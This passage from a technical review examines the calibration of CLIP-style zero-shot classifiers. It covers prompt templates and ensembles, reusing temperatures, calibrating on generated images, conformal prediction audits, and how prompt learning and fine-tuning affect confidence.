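Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) report accuracy and ECE for several templates in *C-TPT*. The table shows their results for two of these templates, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Test set | Accuracy, "a photo of a" (%) | ECE (points) | Accuracy, "an example of" (%) | ECE (points) |
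|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.1 | 2.09 | 55.1 | 2.55 |
| Caltech101 | 85.8 | 4.33 | 80.3 | 7.91 |
| OxfordPets | 83.8 | 5.91 | 75.7 | 2.52 |
| StanfordCars | 55.7 | 4.70 | 55.8 | 4.80 |
| OxfordFlowers | 61.0 | 3.19 | 58.1 | 3.04 |
| Food101 | 74.0 | 3.11 | 75.2 | 3.31 |

On four of the six datasets, the choice of template changed ECE by less than half a point. On the other two, "An example of" was less accurate, but its ECE was much higher on Caltech101 and much lower on OxfordPets. Choosing a template for its accuracy may therefore worsen calibration.

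Yoon and colleagues then compared the 80 hand-written templates that OpenAI published for CLIP, such as "a bad photo of a {class}", "a tattoo of a {class}" and "the origami {class}". They found that some templates had similar accuracy but clearly different ECE.

To explain the difference, they measured how far apart each template places the classes. For each template they took the text embeddings of all $N$ classes, computed their average $\bar{t}$, and then computed the average distance from it:

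$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \bar{t}-t_i\rVert.$$

The comparison included only templates whose accuracy was within 3% of the best on each dataset, to limit the effect of accuracy differences. Templates with higher dispersion tended to have lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.70 for the ResNet-50 model and −0.76 for ViT-B/16.

Yoon and colleagues' examples suggest that calibration depends on how the embeddings group. With the well-calibrated templates "a", "a toy" and "this is a photo of", the embeddings grouped by class, so "dog" in one template was near "dog" in another. With the poorly calibrated "there are {class} objects" and "the nearest shape in this image is", they grouped by template. Yoon and colleagues suggest that very descriptive wording may keep an embedding from settling near its class. A user can avoid such wording when writing a template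 by hand, but can't check a learned prompt for it in the same way.

Geometry partly supports this. An image's similarities to two classes can't differ by more than the distance between the classes' text embeddings, so a template that put all classes at nearly the same point would force nearly equal probabilities. But the limit is loose. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are still 0.45 apart, and a similarity gap of a tenth of that distance is enough for high confidence. Dispersion therefore limits the model's confidence but doesn't determine it. Since ECE ignores the sign of the error, the correlation doesn't show whether the poorly calibrated templates made the model overconfident or underconfident.

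Levine and colleagues also measured ECE across wordings, using 18 templates on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and two on SUN397. Averaged over these, ECE was between 3.17 and 6.68 points for seven models with vision transformers, all trained on 400 million pairs or more. It was about 26.6 points for two ResNet-50 models trained on far smaller collections. The gap between the two groups is much larger than any difference between the two templates in the table above, so the choice of model probably matters more than the wording. The averages don't show how much a single model's ECE varied from template to template.

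Recent work changes the wording more drastically. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tests CLIP on CIFAR-10 with class names in English, Swahili, French and Chinese, but compares accuracy rather than calibration. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) adds relevant class attributes to the prompt to improve calibration at test time. There are no measurements of how ECE changes when a user replaces one ordinary class name with another, such as "sofa" with "couch".

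### What averaging over templates does to confidence

A prompt ensemble combines several templates in the hope that their individual quirks will cancel out. The usual method is to average each class's text embeddings over the templates and use the result as that class's vector. This adds almost no computation, because the user only does it once for each label list.

The details of the averaging affect confidence. CLIP's text embeddings have length one, but the average of several vectors of length one is shorter unless they all point the same way. With $P$ templates and an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ between them, its length is

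$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{P}+\bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{P}\bigr)\rho}.$$

For 80 templates and $\rho = 0.8$, the average has a length of about 0.90. If the user doesn't rescale it to length one, every logit is 10% smaller, which is the same as applying a temperature of about 1.1. In the earlier example with "dog", "wolf" and "fox", rescaling would raise the confidence in "dog" from 88% to 90%.

The lengths of the averages also differ between classes, because the templates agree more closely for some names than for others. Suppose two classes match a picture equally well after rescaling, with a similarity of 0.30, but their averages have lengths of 0.90 and 0.88. Without rescaling, their logits are 27.0 and 26.4, so the first class gets 65% and the second 35%, only because the first class's templates agreed more. Skipping the rescaling can therefore change the predicted class, which changing the temperature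 can't do.

Averaging the logits from the separate templates gives the same logits as using the average embedding without rescaling it, because a dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products.

A user can instead run the softmax for each template and average the probabilities. The ensemble's confidence is then never higher than the average confidence of its members, because the largest average probability can't exceed the average of the largest probabilities. It is lower if the templates disagree about the best class. Likewise, the entropy of the averaged distribution can't fall below the members' average entropy.

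Averaging logits has no such limit. Suppose that with one template "dog" leads "wolf" by 0.04 and ties with "fox", while with another it leads "fox" by 0.04 and ties with "wolf". Each template on its own gives "dog" just under 50%, with an entropy of 0.74. Averaging the probabilities leaves the confidence unchanged and raises the entropy to 1.04. Averaging the logits combines the first template's evidence against "wolf" with the second's evidence against "fox". "Dog" then leads both by 0.02, its confidence rises to 79%, and the entropy falls to 0.67.

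None of these methods is best for calibration in general. Averaging probabilities helps if the individual templates are overconfident. If the templates are already calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident.

Yoon and colleagues tested averaged logits by comparing the prompt "a photo of a" with an ensemble of four similar templates, combining "photo" or "picture" with "a" or "the". For ViT-B/16, the ensemble raised average accuracy on eleven datasets from 63.7% to 64.2%, but ECE also rose, from 4.43 to 5.82 points. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.4% and ECE from 5.04 to 6.10. For ResNet-50, accuracy also rose in both cases, while ECE stayed about the same on the eleven datasets (5.61 to 5.58) and rose from 7.46 to 9.06 on the shifted images.

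The ensemble changed ECE more on some individual datasets than it did on average. On ImageNet-Sketch, it raised ECE from 4.95 to 9.70 points for ViT-B/16 and from 3.15 to 10.9 for the ResNet-50 model. On ImageNet-A, it lowered the ResNet-50 model's ECE from 21.3 to 17.0. The model's accuracy there was about 22%, so an error that large has to be overconfidence, which the ensemble must have reduced. On the texture set DTD, the ensemble halved the ResNet-50 model's ECE but raised ViT-B/16's from 8.50 to 13.8.

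These results show that an ensemble can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. They don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the ensemble is compared with only one of its four templates, and the other three may have been worse calibrated. Separating the effect of averaging from that of the templates would require the ECE of each template and of each way of combining them.

### Weighting templates without labels

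An equal average gives a poor template as much influence as a good one. To weight the templates without labelled images, Allingham and colleagues collected 247 templates written for many tasks and scored each one by the largest logit it produced, averaged over the test images.

This first version favoured templates containing "person". To correct this, they subtracted the average logit that each class and template produced on 20,000 web images and on the test images themselves. They then turned the scores into weights with a softmax, because otherwise the many irrelevant templates would together outweigh the few good ones. The corrected scores favoured templates such as "a drawing of a {}" for ImageNet-R and "satellite view of a {}" for a set of satellite images.

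Over 16 datasets, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 66.06% accuracy with all 247 templates weighted equally and 67.44% with the new weights. The template sets that OpenAI wrote and tuned by hand for each task reached 67.29%. A version that kept only the highest-scoring templates reached 67.73%, but the researchers chose its cut-offs by comparing accuracy across datasets, so this version used some labels.

Allingham and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration. They call a score "overconfident" when it rates a template too highly, not when the classifier's probabilities exceed its accuracy. Their formulas also determine only which class wins. One of them divides the weighted sum of the logits by the number of templates, even though the weights already add up to one. This doesn't affect the choice of class, but applying a softmax to the result would amount to using a temperature of 247, which would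 make the probabilities almost equal. To get a usable confidence from the weighted ensemble, a user would have to drop that division and then measure ECE separately.

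## Correcting a zero-shot classifier with one temperature

Fitting a temperature requires labelled images, but people choose zero-shot classifiers partly to avoid labelling, so they usually have none for their task. The task also changes whenever a user edits the label list, and a temperature fitted on a few hundred labelled images for one list might not suit the next. Temperature scaling is therefore practical here only if a temperature fitted on one task can be used on others.

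### Reusing a temperature from ImageNet

Levine and colleagues treat the temperature as a fixed part of the model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take one CLIP model, meaning one architecture trained on one collection of images and texts.
2. Compute its logits for labelled ImageNet photographs, with the 1,000 class names in the template "a photo of {}".
3. Fit the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood on those photographs.
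4. Divide the model's logits by that number on every later task, whatever the images, names or template.

Someone who downloads a model along with its temperature has to do only the last step. A model with another architecture or other training data needs its own temperature. For the two models that Levine and colleagues plot, the best temperatures were about 1.55 and 1.35. Both are above 1, so these models were overconfident. In the earlier example with "dog", "wolf" and "fox", these temperatures would lower the confidence in "dog" from 88% to 76% and 80%, respectively.

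The researchers tested nine models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, and compared the reused temperature with one fitted on labelled images from the test task. The table gives the average ECE in points. YFCC15M and CC12M are much smaller than the two LAION datasets.

| Model | Training data | No correction | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
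| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.65 | 2.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.17 | 2.38 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.69 | 3.06 | 1.66 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 3.88 | 2.69 | 0.80 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.67 | 2.47 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 26.56 | 6.18 | 3.31 |

The reused temperature improved calibration for every model. For the seven vision transformers, it lowered the average ECE from 4.7 to 2.4 points, while a temperature fitted on the test task lowered it to 1.0. Reuse gave about 60% of the improvement from fitting on the test task, without any labels from that task. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the remaining gap and leave it to future methods.

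The benefit was smaller for models that were already fairly well calibrated. Average calibration error fell from 5.9 to 2.2 points for the transformers trained on LAION-400M, and from 3.8 to 2.6 for those trained on LAION-2B. The two groups' final errors were similar, which suggests that reusing one temperature across tasks removes the error a model makes on every task but leaves the error that varies between tasks.

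The nine models do not include OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on WIT. The ViT-B/16 version of that model was underconfident on Caltech101, where a temperature above 1 would worsen calibration. The three test sets also contain ordinary photographs of objects and scenes, so the experiment changes the label list much more than the image style.

### How far the calibration set can differ from the task

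In *An Empirical Study*, Tu and colleagues varied the calibration set in several ways and measured the effect on their 35 vision-language models.

**Image style.** The low calibration error on renditions and sketches described earlier came from a temperature fitted on ImageNet photographs. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that such a temperature also lowered CLIP models' calibration error on ImageNet-A. Tu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on ImageNet improved calibration on EuroSAT satellite images.

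They also tested whether the similarity of the images predicts how well a temperature carries over. They measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of image features. This distance correlated only weakly with the calibration error, and the similarity of the label lists also mattered. A user choosing between calibration sets should therefore consider the class names as well as the images.

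Tu and colleagues fitted temperatures on CIFAR-10 and on photographs from DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Neither dataset shares ImageNet's label list, but both temperatures considerably reduced the average ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the result held on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Some calibration error remained. Even so, average confidence after scaling correlated with accuracy across the models at above 0.90, so someone choosing between models could rank them by their average confidence on unlabelled images.

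The earlier finding that a temperature carries over between broad and narrow names came from four groupings of ImageNet classes, Entity13, Entity30, Living17 and Nonliving26. Temperatures fitted on photographs and tested on sketches reduced ECE considerably, both from broad to narrow names and from narrow to broad, though not quite as much as when fitting and testing used the same level of detail.

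The error levelled off after 40 to 50 randomly chosen calibration images, even though a set that small contains no pictures from at least 950 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. So few images can be enough because every image, whatever its class, helps estimate the same temperature.

Vector scaling, which fits a separate scale and offset for each class, needed about 5,000 images. It also can't be used with a new label list, because its parameters belong to particular classes. Spline fitting, which learns a smooth curve from raw to corrected confidence, needed about 100 images and transferred between label lists much as a temperature does.

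A temperature fitted with one randomly chosen prompt template, such as "A photo of a {class}", still worked when the classifier used other hand-written templates or class descriptions written by a language model.

Most of these results are averages over many models, so they support reusing a temperature as a default but don't guarantee that it will help a given model on a given task. Fifty labelled images are enough to fit a temperature, so a user who can label that many from the actual task has little reason to reuse one fitted elsewhere.

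### Fitting the temperature on generated images

When nobody can label even 50 images, Tu and colleagues propose generating labeled images instead, a method they call calibration by synthesis. GPT-3 writes descriptions of each class, and Stable Diffusion turns them into images. Each image gets the label of the class whose description produced it. The user then fits a temperature on these images in the normal way and applies it to the classifier's predictions on real images.

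The researchers tried this with one generated image for each narrow class, and with five for each broad class in case the user doesn't know the exact label list in advance. The test images were sketches and new photographs with narrow labels. Images generated from narrow names worked better than those generated from broad names, and often gave a lower error than real ImageNet photographs did. For Living17, the difference can't be due to the number of images, since its 17 broad classes give 85 images and its 68 narrow ones only 68.

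On the sketches, temperatures from the narrow-class images lowered the average ECE from 17 to 7 points. ECE fell from 15 to 5 points on Entity13, from 16 to 4 on Entity30 and from 13 to 5 on Nonliving26. It remained highest on Living17, which covers living things, where it fell from 22 to 12.

The remaining error on Living17 seems to come from a wrong temperature rather than a limit on what a temperature can do. After the correction, the models' overall confidence and accuracy still differed by 11.5 points on average, almost as much as the ECE. This means the errors were still mostly in the same direction, as they were before the correction, so a different temperature could have removed most of them.

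It is unclear why the generated images led to the wrong value. They may have been easier to classify than sketches of the same animals, which would make the fitted temperature too low for the sketches. The image generator can also produce the wrong animal. A picture of a wolf labelled "husky" counts as an error even if the classifier recognises the wolf, and many such pictures would make the temperature too high.

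Tu and colleagues also used the 68 generated Living17 pictures to calibrate models for EuroSAT, and calibration on the satellite images improved. Pictures of animals carry no information about fields and motorways, so calibrating on them must have corrected an error that the models make on many kinds of images. A temperature reused from ImageNet also corrects this error. The comparison with real photographs suggests that tailoring the images to the task helps further, but this evidence comes from four groupings of ImageNet classes, which text-to-image models may generate much better than, say, tissue samples.

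### Errors between classes and between images

A classifier may be underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others. A single temperature can't correct both errors, and ECE can miss them. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures "bus" and 100 "tram", always with 70% confidence, and 90 of the "bus" labels and 50 of the "tram" labels are correct. Its overall accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero, but it is underconfident by 20 points on "bus" predictions and overconfident by 20 points on "tram" predictions.

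Uncertainty also varies from one image to the next, so Jiang and colleagues give each image its own temperature when they correct models that adapt at test time. Another difficulty is that prompt learning can leave a model calibrated on the base classes but overconfident on new ones, as *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) found.

*Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports ten ImageNet classes on which CLIP had an accuracy of 0%, although its overall accuracy was 64.1%. A temperature can't raise accuracy on these classes because it never changes the predicted class. Better calibration might not reveal them either. For example, if a model labels every husky and every malamute "husky" with 70% confidence, and 70% of those pictures show huskies, it is perfectly calibrated on them even though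 it gets every malamute wrong.

Shao and colleagues also found that average accuracy poorly predicts accuracy on the worst classes. For CLIP ViT-B/16, replacing "A photo of a {}." with an ensemble of templates raised overall accuracy from 66.75% to 68.22%, while accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 3.2% to 1.2%.

### What an audit of label sets found

Classifiers that return a set of names, which came up earlier, make failures in particular classes easy to measure. The standard method for building the sets, conformal prediction, aims for a chosen coverage, which is the share of images whose set contains the true name. With a target of 90%, it promises

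$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 0.90,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set returned for image $X$ and $Y$ is the true class. The promise holds if the calibration and test images come from the same distribution. It is also an average over all images and doesn't apply to each class separately.

Sharma and Dutta audited this method on CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP, here trained on LAION-2B) and SigLIP. Their main results use adaptive prediction sets, which work with running totals instead of the fixed probability threshold described earlier:

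1. For each labelled image, sort the names from most to least probable and add up the probabilities down to the true name.
2. Set the threshold at the total that 90% of the labelled images do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the size of the sample.
3. For a new image, return the names whose running totals stay within the threshold.

If four names get 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, their running totals are 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%. A threshold of 96% would return the first three.

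With thresholds fitted on ImageNet photographs, coverage on ImageNet-Sketch was about 86% for all three models, only 4 points below the target. But in the worst classes the prediction sets never contained the correct class name, and 10 to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. With about 50 sketches per class, some variation is expected by chance, so Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor whose true coverage is 90% for every class. Its worst class fell below 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations.

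Average coverage stayed high because the sets contained the true name 97 to 99% of the time when the model's top choice was right. When the top choice was wrong, they contained it only 65 to 75% of the time, and most top choices were wrong in the classes with the lowest coverage. For CLIP, a class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to which classes will have low coverage on sketches.

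Distribution shift is only one cause of low coverage in the worst class. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, that coverage was already about 20%. On StanfordCars, with no shift, CLIP reached the 90% target overall but covered its worst class only 18% of the time.

Sharma and Dutta tried several repairs. The table shows their results for CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch. Conf-OT uses unlabelled test images to realign the model's scores.

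| Method | Labelled sketches needed | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average names per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | No | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class from photographs | No | 87% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT | No | 90% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One threshold per class from sketches | Yes | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

Using labelled sketches of every class was the only approach that raised the worst class's coverage much, but it takes far more labels than fitting a temperature does. With 15 sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class reached only about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the method can't set a finite threshold and returns all 1,000 names. Raising the overall coverage target to 99.9% brought CLIP's worst class to only 31% and increased the average set to 453 names.

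The audit measures coverage, not calibration, so it doesn't show that any model's confidence was wrong. But Sharma and Dutta do report that no temperature gave both small prediction sets and good coverage in the worst classes. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) measures how temperature affects both calibration and prediction sets on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using a CLIP model with a trained classification layer. A temperature of 1.1 lowered the model's ECE from 2.70 to 1.63 points. Coverage in the worst class rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%, and the average adaptive set grew from 9.5 to 11.1 class names.

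Confidence is still useful for deciding which images to pass to a person. Sharma and Dutta kept only the sketches for which CLIP returned at most five names. These were 47% of the total, and accuracy on them was 69%, compared with 48% on all sketches. Ranking by the model's top confidence worked about as well as ranking by set size. A person would still have to handle the other 53%, which include many sketches from the hardest classes.

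## Why prompt learning and fine-tuning upset calibration

Someone with a few labelled images of each class can use them to train the classifier instead of only fitting a temperature. Prompt learning tunes the text around the class names, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the experiments below, both raised accuracy by about 5 to 16 points on the kind of data used for training. But they often made the model overconfident on other classes or kinds of image.

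### How CoOp and KgCoOp learn a prompt

CoOp (context optimization), a widely used method from 2022, replaces the words of the template with vectors that it learns from labelled images:

1. Put $M$ adjustable vectors in place of words such as "a photo of a". The input for class $c$ becomes $t'_c = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c]$, where the last entry stands for the class name. Every class uses the same $M$ vectors.
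2. Run each input through the text encoder and compare the result with the image's vector, as in zero-shot classification. Neither encoder's weights change.
3. Compute the cross-entropy, which is the same negative log-likelihood that temperature scaling minimises, over the labelled images. There are usually 16 per class.
4. Adjust the vectors to lower the cross-entropy, and repeat.

The user can also combine the learned vectors with class names absent from tuning, because any class name can go in the last position. But a prompt that suits the tuned classes may suit other classes less well than the template it replaced.

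KgCoOp (knowledge-guided context optimization) tries to prevent this by keeping the learned prompt close to the hand-written one. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(c_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(\psi(t'_c),\psi(t_c)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is a labelled image, $c_i$ its class, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_c$ the hand-written prompt for class $c$. The first term is CoOp's cross-entropy. The second grows as the embeddings of the tuned classes move away from where the hand-written prompt put them. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is the same as CoOp, and the experiments below use $\lambda = 8$.

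### The test with base and new classes

The standard test splits a dataset's classes into two halves, called base and new. Researchers tune the prompt on images of the base classes only, then measure accuracy and ECE separately on test images from each half. All the images come from the same dataset, so the test isolates a change of classes from a change of image style.

*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* reports results for CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged over 11 datasets, including ImageNet, satellite images, textures, and several datasets of closely related classes such as car models. The table shows some of the methods tested.

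| Method | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | ECE, base (points) | ECE, new (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.49 | 74.32 | 3.58 | 4.61 |
| CoOp | 82.97 | 61.74 | 3.07 | 14.58 |
| DEPT | 83.70 | 65.04 | 6.04 | 14.58 |
| CoCoOp | 80.57 | 72.47 | 3.60 | 6.14 |
| MaPLe | 82.11 | 73.89 | 2.75 | 5.46 |
| KgCoOp | 82.29 | 72.21 | 5.82 | 4.48 |

CoOp slightly improved calibration on the base classes but more than tripled the ECE on new ones. KgCoOp left the new classes about as well calibrated as before but raised the base classes' ECE by more than 2 points.

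### Why new classes become overconfident

The researchers trace CoOp's overconfidence to the text embeddings. Cross-entropy falls when an image becomes more similar to its own class relative to the others. Because the image vectors are fixed, tuning can only do this by moving the class embeddings, and it tends to push them apart. All classes share the same learned prompt vectors, so the embeddings of new classes spread out too. The top score's lead then widens for every class, which raises confidence. Accuracy also rises on base classes, so the model stays calibrated there, but it doesn't rise on new classes, where the model becomes overconfident.

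To check this, the researchers measured the average distance from each class embedding to its nearest neighbours. On the human-action dataset UCF101, CoOp increased this distance for both base and new classes. On the texture dataset DTD, it also widened the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others for both. Strengthening KgCoOp's regularisation brought the distances back towards those of the zero-shot model. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers varied the regularisation directly.

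They also prove the link between spread and confidence in a simplified case. If a classifier has two classes and its logits are independent draws from the same normal distribution, a larger variance gives a higher average confidence. The proof doesn't involve true labels, so it can explain why confidence rises but not whether accuracy rises to match.

The finding can be consistent with the earlier result that hand-written templates that spread the classes more widely tend to have lower ECE. Spreading the classes helps if a template places them so close together that the model is underconfident, but CoOp's prompts may spread the new classes too far.

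However, wider leads only partly explain CoOp's poor calibration on new classes. The paper describes accuracy on these classes as nearly unchanged, but its results show a fall from 74.32% to 61.74%. The difference between average confidence and average accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so on new classes CoOp's average confidence was at most 76.3% and the zero-shot model's was at least 69.7%. Confidence therefore rose by less than 7 points while accuracy fell by 12.6, so the lost accuracy accounts for at least about two thirds of the shift towards overconfidence.

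The other methods in the table fit this reading. DEPT, the only other method that lost much accuracy on new classes, has the same high ECE on those classes as CoOp, while the methods that kept their accuracy above 72% have an ECE between 4 and 7 points. The wider leads still matter, because CoOp's confidence should have fallen along with its accuracy but did not.

### Why KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes

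KgCoOp stops the embeddings from spreading, which limits the rise in confidence. Accuracy on the base classes still rises by almost 13 points, more than confidence does.

The paper describes KgCoOp as preserving the zero-shot model's confidence. That description is roughly right for new classes but too strong for base classes. By the same arithmetic as before, average confidence on base classes was at most 73.1% for the zero-shot model and at least 76.5% for KgCoOp, so it rose by at least 3 points, though by much less than accuracy.

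Papers disagree about whether CoOp is underconfident on base classes. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration* reports that CoOp is well calibrated on them. A year earlier, *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven prompt learning methods on 11 datasets and concluded that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. The two papers share a first author and mostly use the same CLIP model.

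Much of the disagreement disappears when each method is considered separately. The 2024 conclusion is about tuned models in general, and it fits KgCoOp well. CoOp's average ECE is 3.07 points, so it could be slightly underconfident, but by no more than about 3 points on average, which is less than the zero-shot model's total error. The papers also illustrate their claims with different datasets, flower species in 2024 and car models in 2025, and the direction of the error could differ between the two. Signed errors for each method and dataset would resolve the disagreement. Until those are available, it is reasonable to treat CoOp as close to calibrated on base classes and to expect underconfidence mainly from methods that restrain the prompt.

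### Why one temperature can't correct a tuned model

A temperature fitted on ImageNet transferred fairly well to other tasks for zero-shot models, because much of their calibration error was common to all tasks. Tuning removes this advantage because it changes the relation between confidence and accuracy for only some classes.

Suppose that before tuning, the top name always leads a single rival by 0.02 at a scale of 100, so the model is 88% confident, and that it is right 88% of the time on both base and new classes. Tuning widens the lead to 0.03 everywhere, which raises confidence to 95%. Accuracy rises to 95% on the base classes but stays at 88% on the new ones. A temperature fitted on the base classes would be 1, because the model is already calibrated there, and would leave it overconfident by 7 points on the new classes. A temperature fitted on the new classes would be 1.5, which would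 correct the error there but lower confidence on the base classes to 88%, 7 points too low. Any temperature in between would leave an error in both groups.

The same problem arises when the base classes are the ones that need correcting. Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP on ImageNet with ProDA, another prompt-learning method, which left it underconfident on base classes. Fitting a temperature on those classes lowered their ECE from 4.82 to 1.94 points but raised it on new classes from 1.59 to 3.90, because the correction increased confidence on all images, including those from new classes, which didn't need it. A scaling method that accounts for how densely the training data surround each image lowered ECE on base classes further, to 0.73, but raised it on new classes by about as much, to 3.86. The researchers couldn't use correction methods based on binning or fitted step functions for new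 classes at all, because those methods require probabilities for the classes on which they were fitted.

A single temperature may not suit all the new classes either. On a dataset of car models, Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each new class's text embedding to those of the nearest base classes. The tuned model was more confident, and more overconfident, on more distant classes, and temperature scaling made the overconfidence on those classes worse. The researchers therefore propose a temperature that depends on the predicted class.

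### New images of the same classes

Tuning can also upset calibration when the images change but the classes stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration* tuned CoOp on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested it on shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Test set | Accuracy, zero-shot (%) | Accuracy, CoOp (%) | ECE, zero-shot (points) | ECE, CoOp (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 71.44 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
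| ImageNet-V2 | 60.87 | 63.55 | 2.44 | 4.19 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.09 | 45.76 | 4.88 | 8.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.81 | 47.81 | 8.34 | 15.34 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98 | 73.74 | 3.51 | 0.80 |

These results isolate the effect of confidence better than the test with new classes, because accuracy hardly changed on three of the shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was identical before and after tuning but ECE almost doubled, so the increase must come from changes in confidence. On ImageNet-R, ECE fell while accuracy stayed the same, which would happen if the zero-shot model was underconfident on renditions and tuning raised its confidence to about the right level.

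Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, studied this kind of shift and give a different explanation. They compared zero-shot CLIP with CoOp, with adapters (small trained modules that transform CLIP's embeddings) and with prompt tuning at test time. All three improved accuracy and worsened calibration on shifted images. The researchers attribute this to an increase in the range of the logits, meaning the difference between the largest and the smallest:

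$$R(l) = \max_k l_k - \min_k l_k.$$

A growing logit norm (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) can't be the cause of the adapted models' worse calibration, although earlier work blamed it for miscalibration in ordinary classifiers. Murugesan and colleagues found that the adapted models had a smaller norm than the zero-shot model, but a wider range of logits and worse calibration. They also point out that adding the same positive number to every logit increases the norm if the logits are positive, but leaves the probabilities unchanged, while multiplying every logit by a number above 1 increases both the range and the top confidence.

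The range is still an imperfect measure of confidence, which depends mostly on the logits closest to the highest one, as it did with longer label lists. In the example with "dog", "wolf" and "fox", lowering the smallest logit from 22 to 12 would triple the range from 5 to 15 but raise confidence by only half a percentage point. The range indicates confidence well if tuning widens all the gaps between logits together, as multiplication does.

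The two explanations are compatible. For prompt learning, they describe successive steps. The class embeddings move apart, so an image's similarities to them can differ more. This widens the gaps between logits and raises confidence. The range explanation also applies to methods that leave the text embeddings unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration* tested one of these, visual prompt tuning, which learns extra inputs for the image encoder. Its average ECE on four datasets was 4.97 points on base classes and 6.99 on new ones, so spreading text embeddings can't be the only cause of miscalibration.

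The wider range and the wider spread both explain why confidence rises, but miscalibration follows only where accuracy fails to rise with it. CoOp's embeddings also spread on base classes, where calibration improved.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

Full fine-tuning changes far more of the model than prompt learning does. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) examined it on ImageNet, the four shifted sets in the table above and ObjectNet. Besides standard fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the study tested methods designed to protect accuracy on shifted images. LP-FT trains a classification layer first, then the rest of the model. FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's original contrastive objective and pairs each image with a sentence containing its class name.

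*General Response*, a reply to reviewers, gives detailed figures for CLIP ViT-B/16. Each cell in the table lists the ImageNet value first, then the average for the five shifted sets. The last two columns show ECE after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs in one and on artificially perturbed ones in the other.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, ordinary photographs | ECE, perturbed photographs |
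|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33 / 58.39 | 5.70 / 7.36 | 5.61 / 7.52 | 18.73 / 14.44 |
| Standard | 81.53 / 57.50 | 4.63 / 12.59 | – | 9.65 / 8.22 |
| LP-FT | 82.17 / 58.22 | 6.95 / 19.35 | 3.82 / 9.79 | 14.34 / 10.60 |
| FLYP | 82.69 / 59.40 | 6.35 / 18.36 | 3.92 / 12.17 | 5.39 / 8.66 |

The dash replaces two numbers that are identical to the uncorrected ones in the source, probably through a copying error.

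Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 to 14 points but barely changed it on the shifted sets, where ECE rose by 5 to 12 points. FLYP had the best accuracy on shifted images but one of the highest calibration errors. Other encoders gave similar results. Average ECE on the shifted sets rose from 9.55 points to between 21 and 33 with ResNet-50, and from 7.11 to between 14 and 26 with the larger ViT-L/14.

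Temperature scaling helps these models more than it helps CoOp on new classes, because they tend to be overconfident on all images. But no single temperature is right for both ImageNet and the shifted sets. With a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs, FLYP has an ECE of 12.17 points on the shifted sets. Fitting on perturbed photographs instead lowers this to 8.66 but raises ECE on ImageNet from 3.92 to 5.39. For standard fine-tuning, the same change lowers ECE on the shifted sets by about 4 points and doubles it on ImageNet. For LP-FT, it raises ECE on both.

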